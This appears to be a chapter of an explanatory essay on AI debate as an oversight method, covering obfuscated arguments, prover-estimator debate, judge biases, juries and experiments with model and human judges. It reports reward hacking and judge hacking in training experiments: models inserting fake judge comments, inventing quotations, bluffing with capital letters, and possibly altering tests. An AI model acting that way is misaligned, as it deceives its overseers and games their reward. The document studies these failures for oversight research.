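Writing out a complete argument gives up much of what made debate attractive. In the prime-counting debate, Alice never had to list all the primes, because she and Bob narrowed the dispute to one number. But when debaters have limited computing power, this narrowing allows obfuscated arguments, which people had already encountered while debating physics problems in OpenAI's trials.

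*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with another example about primes. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no efficient method for finding them is known. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on this. Alice now divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about some range, but not which one. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about it is true and he loses.

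If Bob guesses, and one range in ten is false in each of five rounds, he will find the error about once in 100,000 debates.

In this example, the judge only has to divide one number by another at the end of the debate. Alice still wins almost every debate with a false answer, even if the judge always divides correctly. The strongest form of the judge assumption is therefore not enough to make the honest debater win.

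In this case, a better rule might let Bob show the judge the result of the quick test. That wouldn't help if he knew Alice was wrong from something he couldn't lay out, such as long experience with similar problems. Making Alice lose whenever the debaters can't settle which part is false wouldn't work either, because if the number really were prime, she could defend the truth with the same list of ranges and would still lose.

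### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem by changing what Bob has to do. Alice, now called the prover, still divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim, and in the last round they compare Bob's probability with human judgement.

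Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If this is the last round, Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. She gains the gap between his figure and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) if she is right, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. Suppose she picks at random and says the figure is too low. She has a nine in ten chance of picking a true subclaim and gaining 0.1, and a one in ten chance of picking the false one and losing 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer gives her an advantage.

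Alice might know more than this about where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can still produce probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. In theoretical terms, he needs only somewhat more computing power than she has, but the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

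The protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can undermine a good argument by doubting many subclaims a little. She can reliably win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose she claims that most of 99 studies support a drug. If she counts 66 in favour, 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but if she counts 50, one is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity to errors with a number ρ. If each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In this example, ρ is about 4 when she counts 66 studies and 50 when she counts 50.

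A mathematical proof is usually unstable, because one wrong step can invalidate it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but does not help a dishonest Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean.

The guarantee also requires that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her own argument. If both conditions hold often enough, and training comes close enough to an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This is a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. For the guarantee to reach 95 per cent correct answers, with ρ at 4 and subclaims nested five deep, each condition may fail on only about one question in 400,000.

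The first version of this proof had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and repaired the error and joined as authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. It still assumes, as in 2023, that human judgement is an oracle whose answer in the last round is the truth. Stability limits the damage from small errors in subclaims, but it does not correct mistakes that people make consistently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protocols that reduce systematic human error to future work.

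### How many human judgements a debate needs

Human judges have limited time, so theorists have also asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits. Suppose the answer to a question comes from a circuit of a million simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads about 23 bits, about 20 for the gate's number and one each for its output and two inputs, and checks whether the output fits the inputs. For essentially everything that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

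This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. It also assumes the judge checks a gate without error. It measures the judge's work by the number of bits read, but a single question of judgement, such as whether a study is sound, may take a person a day.

The requirements are greater when the debaters have limited power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler procedure. Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too unstable. If it is, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice counts 66 of 99 studies in favour when there is no majority. At least 17 of those 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob will pick a false one at least a quarter of the time, even if he doesn't know which they are.

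If the subclaims are nested five deep and ρ is 4 at each level, one run of the debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. The debaters therefore have to repeat the debate several thousand times to be nearly sure of catching a lie, and each run that reaches the bottom ends in one human judgement. Checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion human judgements. Honesty is also a better strategy here than in prover-estimator debate, because it is best for each debater whatever the other does, and on every question instead of on average.

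Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box. They count both Bob's predictions of human judgement and the judge's own answers. According to them, all earlier theory of debate treats judgement this way, so further progress depends on relaxing the assumption. They think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like a program's code, but they leave room for other kinds of knowledge about it. Experiments on how people judge might supply some of that knowledge.

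Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater because they doubt that two AI systems will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful. In their main setting, the final result must stay the same even if a small share of the human answers change. The judge can then check a sample of those answers, because a few undetected errors won't change the result. They justify this condition partly by pointing out that people make mistakes, and suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote would reduce random mistakes but not systematic ones.

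### The other premises of the guarantee

Buhl and colleagues break their four conditions for relying on debate into smaller premises. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an isolated datacentre, which the company resets after each run of perhaps 12 hours, and it doesn't deal with questions of value. They built the argument around prover-estimator debate, before the correction of its proof. Its premises are:

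| Premise | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play at an equilibrium | A proof | The proof must fit real AI systems |
| Training has settled down | Further training brings little improvement | It may have settled in the wrong place |
| Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Results for much simpler games | Turning intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments may take very long debates |
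| The debaters are not holding back winning arguments | Tests still to be invented | Nobody knows a robust method |
| Debate gives nearly the same result as the full tree of arguments | A proof | Obfuscated arguments |
| The full tree is a good way of finding the truth | Theoretical arguments | Some truths are hard to argue for step by step, and a debater could use one word in different senses on different branches |
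| People's verdicts contain little systematic error | Trial debates | Results in mathematics may not carry over to other fields |
| A model that imitates those verdicts adds little systematic error | Tests of its ability to scheme and deceive | It might misrepresent people's judgement on purpose |
| Small errors do not change the result of the full tree | None yet | Important questions may be unstable |
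| The error rate stays low once the system is in use | Continued training | The developer must retrain often enough |
| Serious harm would take more wrong actions than the system can get away with | Analysis of possible attacks | Separate runs might coordinate, or the system might become more capable |

A second copy of the system, which advises the company's staff, needs a similar argument of its own, and so do the two copies together.

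This argument depends on the premise about people's verdicts because a well-designed debate reproduces the result of the full tree, including any mistake that people make on many branches. The developer couldn't make up for such a mistake with a better proof about the protocol or more training.

Good judges are not enough either, because the guarantee's other premises can fail even when every verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate leads the judge to believe.

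Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to make the assumption about human judges easier to meet. A developer could give judges better tools, choose carefully how many judges to use and what kind, or let debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. Restricting the agent to AI research should remove some moral and emotional biases, though not ordinary failures of reasoning. In fields without known answers, a developer can look for biases that psychologists have described, but may miss others. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable.

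## Why occasional judge errors can decide the outcome

How much error a developer can accept depends on the kind of error. Two judges might each decide 95 per cent of points correctly, with one making mistakes when their concentration lapses and the other always misjudging the same kind of point. They would get the same score on an ordinary test, but a debater trained to win can exploit the second judge's errors much more.

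The first judge's mistakes are random, so repeating the check removes most of them. If three such judges check the same point independently, the majority is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. Repetition doesn't fix the second judge's mistakes, because they are systematic. A judge who always treats correlation as proof of causation will do so again on a second reading, and so will two colleagues with the same habit.

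If Alice wins with a false statement because the judge's attention lapsed, the same statement will fail 19 of the next 20 times, and training will discourage it. But if the judge always gets that kind of statement wrong, it will keep winning and training will strengthen it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts the same effect when people review research by AI systems, with the remaining mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

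Irving gives an example of a systematic error that could matter a great deal. Many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on AI systems that do safety research. People like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, so a debater who argues that a scheme is safe would start with an advantage.

### An argument with 20 steps

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 20 steps, each of which the judge can check. She needs only one false step to reach the wrong conclusion, and she can put it anywhere in the argument. The judge consistently misjudges 5 per cent of the types of step that arguments use, and each step independently has a 5 per cent chance of being one of those types.

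If an argument has 20 steps, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being one the judge would get wrong, the chance that it contains no such step is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In the other 64 per cent of cases, Alice, the dishonest debater, makes such a step the false one. Bob, her opponent, points to it, but the judge checks it and sides with Alice.

| The judge's errors | Where Alice puts the false step | Alice wins, one judge | Alice wins, majority of three similar judges |
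|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on 5% of checks | Anywhere | 5% | 0.7% |
| Systematic, on 5% of step types | On a step picked at random | 5% | 5% |
| Systematic, on 5% of step types | On a step the judge gets wrong, if there is one | 64% | 64% |

An experiment with debaters who know nothing about the judge's habits would measure the 5 per cent in the middle row, but training pushes debaters towards the 64 per cent in the last row.

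Similarly, an honest Alice can lose if the judge reliably rejects certain types of true step, because a dishonest Bob only has to dispute one of them.

The result depends on several assumptions. If steps of the same type tend to occur together, fewer arguments contain a bad step. In the extreme case where all 20 steps of an argument are of one type, only 5 per cent of arguments contain one. But Alice chooses which argument to make, and if she has three unrelated arguments for her answer, the chance that at least one contains a bad step is 95 per cent.

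The argument may also hold up when some of its steps are false. If its conclusion survives any two false steps, Alice needs three steps that the judge gets wrong, and only about 8 per cent of arguments have that many. Prover-estimator debate requires this kind of stability. Stability helps less if Alice can build an argument mostly from steps the judge gets wrong.

The most important assumption is that Bob cannot change the judge's mind. Suppose Alice says that a drug is dangerous because people who take it die more often. Bob could reply that people in hospitals also die more often than people in hotels, which doesn't show that hospitals kill them. A judge who sees the point will reject Alice's step. If Bob can correct the judge on half of the types the judge would otherwise get wrong, Alice's 64 per cent falls to 40 per cent, and if he can correct nine in ten, it falls to just under 10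 per cent.

There is some evidence that a debating opponent helps, at least with machine judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a system trained against an AI judge learned to fool it, and adding an opponent reduced the problem.

### Low error rates can mislead

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, look for a form of debate that would tolerate systematic human errors even if nobody knows where they are. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly. Defining this fraction requires a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up.

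The distribution of questions could describe those that people normally receive or those that trained debaters bring to them, and the two may be very different. Suppose people are wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary questions, and debaters learn to end half of their debates on questions from that 1 per cent. People would then give the wrong answer at the end of half of all debates, even though their error rate on ordinary questions would still be 1 per cent. Hilton and Irving conclude that a low error rate on ordinary questions isn't enough for safety. A developer can watch trained debaters to see which questions they ask, but still has to assume that people answer those questions well.

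The proposed remedy applies when Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob may mark a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up despite errors on any such set. If her case depends on one narrow kind of human judgement, she loses, even if people make that judgement correctly.

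Bob can't write down such a large set. Hilton and Irving therefore use a copy of him, called Cliff, saved after Bob has seen the question under debate. Cliff says whether each further question belongs to the set, and the developer resets him every time so that his answers can't depend on earlier ones. Sampling questions from μ shows whether he places too many in the set. But Cliff has to work out a great deal before he knows where the debate will go.

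One reader objected that the rule might block honest arguments too. Each dispute depends on a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could mark every question relevant to it and stay within his limit. Since Bob knows what the debate is about before anyone copies him, the objection seems right unless μ is restricted to questions close to the dispute.

It is also hard to choose ε when nobody knows the right answers. The discussion under the post contains two suggestions. A developer could estimate ε by paying for better answers to a sample of questions, for instance from teams of experts with more time, but this could miss any error that the experts share. Or the developer could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. This only shows how much protection is possible while the system stays useful, which may be less than is needed to guard against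 people's errors.

### The threshold model

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability. They see debate as an amplifier that removes strong judges' biases and adds reasoning they could not have done alone, but makes weak judges' biases worse.

Strong judges in this sense can still be biased. Irving and Askell imagine a biased judge who adjusts once somebody reveals the bias, and think that debates before this judge could come out unbiased. Another strong judge can check facts but doesn't know where to look, and an honest debater can show them. A judge below the threshold has so much confirmation bias that they accept misleading evidence for what they already believe and reject any argument that shows why it is misleading. The best strategy for winning over this judge might be quite malicious. These judges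 differ mostly in how they respond to correction, which Alice's success also depended on in the 20-step example.

Irving and Askell called the threshold model "only intuition" and gave two ways it could fail. There might be a wide middle range of ability in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also didn't know which side of the threshold people are on, and believed it would take experiments to find out.

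Whether the threshold is sharp depends on how a judge's small advantages and weaknesses add up. In Sornwanee's model it is very sharp, because a long debate multiplies even the slightest tendency to favour truth or falsehood. In the 20-step example, Alice's chances instead fall gradually as Bob gets better at correcting the judge.

Doubts about a single threshold also apply within one debate. A person may be good at judging arithmetic and bad at judging statistics, and a debate about whether a drug works may involve both. Alice will put her false step in the statistics. So the judge has to be above the threshold on every skill that the debaters can make the verdict depend on, not just on average.

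### Juries

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at the University of Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy for this judge hacking, he proposed debate-by-jury, which adds judges with different blind spots. He argued that a jury helps when its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much a jury could help. Suppose 11 judges decide independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which happens with probability

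Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. The effect grows with the size of the jury:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

The same people can be in the top row for some questions and in the bottom row for others. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time on nine questions out of ten, but a common bias makes each of them right only 30 per cent of the time on the tenth. Overall, a single judge is right 66 per cent of the time and a jury of 11 is right 84 per cent of the time. But on the questions where the bias operates, a single judge is right 30 per cent of the time and the jury only 8 per cent. A developer who looked only at the overall score would think that the jury had made debate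 safer, while a debater who could steer towards the biased questions would win more often than with a single judge. Voudouris makes the same point, that taking a vote can amplify shared biases.

Juries can be extremely effective when the judges have different blind spots. In the 20-step example, suppose that each of 11 judges is reliably wrong about 5 per cent of step types, independently of the others. Alice needs a step that at least six of them get wrong, and only about one argument in 8,600 contains one. If all 11 judges have the same blind spots, the share of arguments containing such a step is again 64 per cent. Even if only a fifth of each judge's blind spots are common to the whole jury, 18 per cent of arguments still contain a step that every judge gets wrong, and adding more judges who share those blind spots won't reduce that figure.

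Correlated errors limit juries in a similar way. *SLMJury (2026)*, which compares small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much the jury's error varies. In a jury of K members who are each wrong with probability q, and whose errors have an average correlation of r, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

q(1 − q)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the variance keeps shrinking as the jury grows. But when r is 0.2, a jury of 11 reduces the variance only as much as 3.7 independent judges would, and no jury can reduce it more than five independent judges would. The strongest models in the study shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

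Weighting the judges' votes could help. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, point out that if we know how often each independent reviewer is right, there is a best way to weight their votes. A reviewer who is usually wrong would get a negative weight. But to use this against judge hacking, a developer would need to know how reliable each judge is on each type of step, including types that no debater has used yet.

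In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how to use jurors' confidence, what kind of diversity helps, whether jurors should talk before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models. Mixed juries might help with biases that nearly all people share, provided the models did not pick up the same biases from human writing.

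They also consider it crucial that a jury hold up against the worst claims debaters can reach, rather than typical ones, which is much harder to test. Carro and colleagues found that voting improved human judges' verdicts, but they acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the result concerns average performance.

### What has to be measured

Three unknown quantities determine how much room a dishonest debater has in these examples. Let b be the share of step types that a typical judge gets reliably wrong, s the share of those errors that the whole jury has in common, and c the share that an honest debater can correct by argument. If the jury is large and diverse enough to outvote the errors that its members don't share, and shared errors are as easy to correct as others, the share of n-step arguments in which a lie can win is about

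1 − (1 − b × s × (1 − c))ⁿ.

If b is 5 per cent, s and c are each one half, and there are 20 steps, this comes to 22 per cent. The values of b, s and c can't be proved from the rules of debate.

To estimate b, researchers have to test people on the types of step trained debaters would use. Finding no errors in a small test proves little. If judges handled 300 randomly chosen types of step without a systematic error, they could still be reliably wrong about 1 per cent of all types, at 95 per cent confidence. With a single judge whom nobody can correct, a debater could then exploit such a step in 18 per cent of 20-step arguments. To bring that figure below 1 per cent, researchers would need to test about 6,000 types without finding a systematic error.

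To estimate s, researchers have to give many people the same questions and record who makes which mistakes. They need to know the correct answers, because jurors who agree may all be right or all be wrong.

For c, the experiment needs honest debaters who are as good at explaining a mistake as their opponents are at hiding it. It also has to let dishonest debaters try to talk judges out of correct verdicts. A judge who accepts any confident correction would seem easy to help when the honest debater spoke last, but a dishonest debater who spoke last could mislead that judge just as easily.

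## What experiments without human judges can show

Researchers need human judges to measure b, s and c. With a machine judge, they can still test the assumption in the 20-step example that debaters rewarded for winning will find the judge's systematic errors. They can also follow debaters through a whole training run, which takes more verdicts than researchers can collect from human judges.

### The digit experiment

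Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge, a small neural network. Each debater names a digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen six (or four, in a harder version). They cannot misreport a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead. The judge then decides which of the two digits fits the pixels better.

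Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained the judge on images reduced to a few random pixels, each labelled with the correct digit. It learned to identify the digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four. They then held the judge fixed. Training it further during the debates would have required the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has them.

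The debaters were search programs rather than trained systems. Before each move, they simulated 10,000 continuations and ran the judge on the outcome of each, so the liar could test how the judge would respond to particular sets of pixels. One debater always argued for the true digit. The liar argued for each of the nine false digits in separate games and won the image if it won any of those games.

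| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Irving and colleagues emphasised the results in the last column, but these are not quite comparable with those in the first. The judge alone has to pick from ten digits, while the judge in a debate with a committed liar only compares two. When the liar doesn't have to commit, the judge picks from all ten, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. Debate still helps on this fairer comparison, but less. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, the honest side won 51.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels.

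A lying debater who hasn't committed to a digit can switch to whichever false digit the pixels suggest. The vacation debate had a rule against such switching, under which Alice loses if she changes her answer from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. The experiment is good evidence that such a rule can make a large difference.

The experiment also shows how a search for winning moves concentrates on a judge's weak points. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were fairly scattered. In debates, successful lies mostly convinced it that another digit was an 8 or a 9, for instance that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

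The judge was competent because the experimenters had trained it on the right answers, and it had no opinions that a debater could appeal to. The experiment therefore doesn't test the judge assumption. It also doesn't show whether training makes debaters honest, since these debaters were not trained and one of them was required to be honest.

### Training against a weaker model

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters on competition-style mathematics problems, starting from a language model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model supplies the reward. Here that model was a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, and the model in training soon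 overtook it. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

They compared three kinds of training:

- Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
- Bob, who is the same model in a different role, criticises Alice's solution before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob's is the rest.
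- Alice earns her reward for right answers directly, with no judge.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob, 74.7 per cent with him and 77.3 per cent when she trained on the right answers. The two-point gain from debate is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is. The difference after the peak was more important. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising. A developer without the right answers could not see when accuracy peaked, so would not know when to stop training.

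Alice, training alone, learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob into her solutions. She did this in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Theory predicts this kind of judge hacking, in which a debater learns to exploit one weakness habitually. An experiment can show this only if the debaters are learning, whoever the judge is.

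The tricks also carried over easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training data, Alice's skill at persuading the judge dropped less on unfamiliar problems than her skill at mathematics did when she was trained on right answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make similar errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater might learn a trick on a few questions and use it on all the others.

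Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit on his critiques, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Because of this experience, Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking by default when debate between current models is unrestricted. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

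Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers had instructed him to confirm correct solutions, and he often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. When they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, but training brought her to about the same peak accuracy as before. Both results support the 2019 argument's premise that training favours whatever the judge rewards, even against explicit instructions.

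In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team defends Bob's role by comparing him to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, a user sees only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks improve that answer. Irving and colleagues had a stronger hope in 2018, that both debaters would end up telling the truth.

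One of the smaller experiments comes closest to testing whether a judge rewards the truth. The researchers held Alice fixed and trained Bob using the correct answers. When they rewarded him for saying correctly whether her solution was right, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So Bob could tell right answers from wrong ones but had trouble persuading this judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to change, and Kenton and colleagues don't know which.

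More debate can partly make up for a worse judge. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. Without Bob, Alice quickly fooled it with remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Bob's critiques helped, although he often invented quotations from her solution and the judge tended to believe him. Letting Alice reply helped further, bringing her accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the stronger judge.

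### Verdicts without training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests, without training any models, whether a critic makes a weaker model's verdicts more accurate. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The comparison was a form of consultancy in which the first model argued for its own solution and no critic replied. This is a fairer baseline than an adviser that has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

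The experiments covered five pairs of stronger and weaker models. The judge's score measured how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. In three pairs, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. A second adviser arguing without a critic did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems, so the gain did not come simply from using more computation.

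Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, and neither held in the other two. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of them when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. With a critic present, the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairs, the study cannot separate the effects of the two conditions or establish that they hold more generally.

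Rebuttals after the critic's first statement had no effect on the verdicts. In DeepMind's training runs with the weakened judge, however, a rebuttal helped, perhaps because Bob had learned to bluff by then and Alice could answer him. A test with untrained debaters can therefore miss the value of a rule as well as the danger of a trick. Elasky and colleagues make no claim about training.

### From model judges to people

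Of these results, the one most likely to apply to people is that training strengthens whatever exploits a judge's systematic errors. The DeepMind team suspects that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

Models are a poor guide to how often people make such errors, which ones they make and whether an opponent can correct them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, changing as little else as they could, and compared models' preferences with people's. Language models acting as evaluators chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people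 in 39.4 per cent of cases.

Length also affects models and people differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how wordy a text was correlated at 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A word limit fixed DeepMind's debates when the judge was a model that favoured long critiques. People might find the same critiques tiresome, and the limit would not correct a bias that only people have.

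Kenton and colleagues recognise that their judge and debaters, which have similar designs and training data, may poorly represent people supervising a far more capable system. They also point out that AI companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, an arrangement their experiment resembles quite closely. People would then design the rules of debate and audit the results instead of judging every answer. But an auditor deciding whether a model was right to approve a research plan needs much the same ability as a judge.

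### Judges trained on human verdicts

A developer could try to make a model judge more like a person by training it to predict people's verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed such training in 2018 to save human time. They expected the predictor to need less ability than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than debating.

Like a majority vote, such a predictor removes much of people's random error but not their systematic errors. Suppose 70 per cent of people accept an argument that treats correlation as causation. A debater who uses it wins 70 per cent of the time in front of a randomly chosen person, but every time in front of a model that always gives the most likely human verdict.

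*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how ordinary training on human preferences can pass on errors that depend on the raters' state when they judge. In the standard model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. If a shared bias moves that probability from 50 to 53 per cent, the fitted difference moves from zero to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, and the reward model learns the bias as a real difference in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise concludes that judge models trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the biases in those evaluations.

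Irving and colleagues suggested checking a predictor by showing it and a person the same debate. This would reveal errors the predictor added, but a predictor that reproduced every human mistake would still pass.

A model trained on human choices may well add biases of its own. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the human choices used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. On the rewritten answers, the reward models' choices about jargon differed from those of most people more than half the time. The models may have turned a slight tendency in the data into a rule that people don't follow. Additional training on examples that penalised the five features reduced the average disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. This brought the models' choices closer to people's but didn't necessarily make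 them more accurate.

With a learned judge, the assumption about human judges applies to the people whose verdicts trained the model, instead of the people who would have judged each debate. Systematic errors in the training verdicts still determine which false arguments can win, and the developer also has to show that the model adds few errors of its own.

The assumption is unnecessary only where a machine can check the answer, as with DeepMind's mathematics problems. On those problems, training on the right answers worked better than debate. Even in programming, automatic tests check only part of what people want. The DeepMind team notes that code should also be easy to maintain, and that an AI system might alter the tests to pass them. For tasks without a reliable check, the team suggests using a stronger model's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth, but somebody would first have to establish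 that the stronger model was right.

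## Debates in which people play every role

Studying how people respond to a clever lie, or to an opponent who exposes it, requires human judges rather than machine ones. From about 2018 to 2023, while language models were still poor debaters, researchers did this with people in all three roles, as Irving and Askell had proposed.

### OpenAI's informal trials

The first trials took place at OpenAI and were closer to games than experiments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an image debate in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge did not. The debaters could tell the judge anything and draw rectangles to show where things were. At the end, each debater revealed one pixel of the photograph, and these pixels were the only information that could not be false.

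In one example, the honest debater draws a rectangle around a dog's long, floppy ear. The dishonest debater marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that a cat's head would then have to be next to the ear, where there is only brick. The dishonest debater says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater answers that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but this rectangle is all one colour. The dishonest debater resigns.

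Each reply committed the liar to a claim about a smaller part of the picture, until a single pixel could have shown that the claim was false. The honest debater won most of these games, but Irving and Askell couldn't tell whether the same would hold for AI debaters. They put off a full experiment until someone could design it more carefully.

They also tried debates between experts, with a layperson as judge. One question was whether PP and BPP, two classes of problems defined by what computers that make random choices can solve, are probably equal. BPP requires the probability of a right answer to be comfortably above one half, while PP allows any probability above one half. The debaters could quote part of a definition from Wikipedia, and they wrote most of the transcript without involving the judge, so that the judge couldn't identify the liar by their manner.

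The layperson who judged this debate picked the dishonest debater because they had misunderstood the question, not because a clever lie had persuaded them. The honest debater could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding but never learned of it, because the format hid the judge's thinking.

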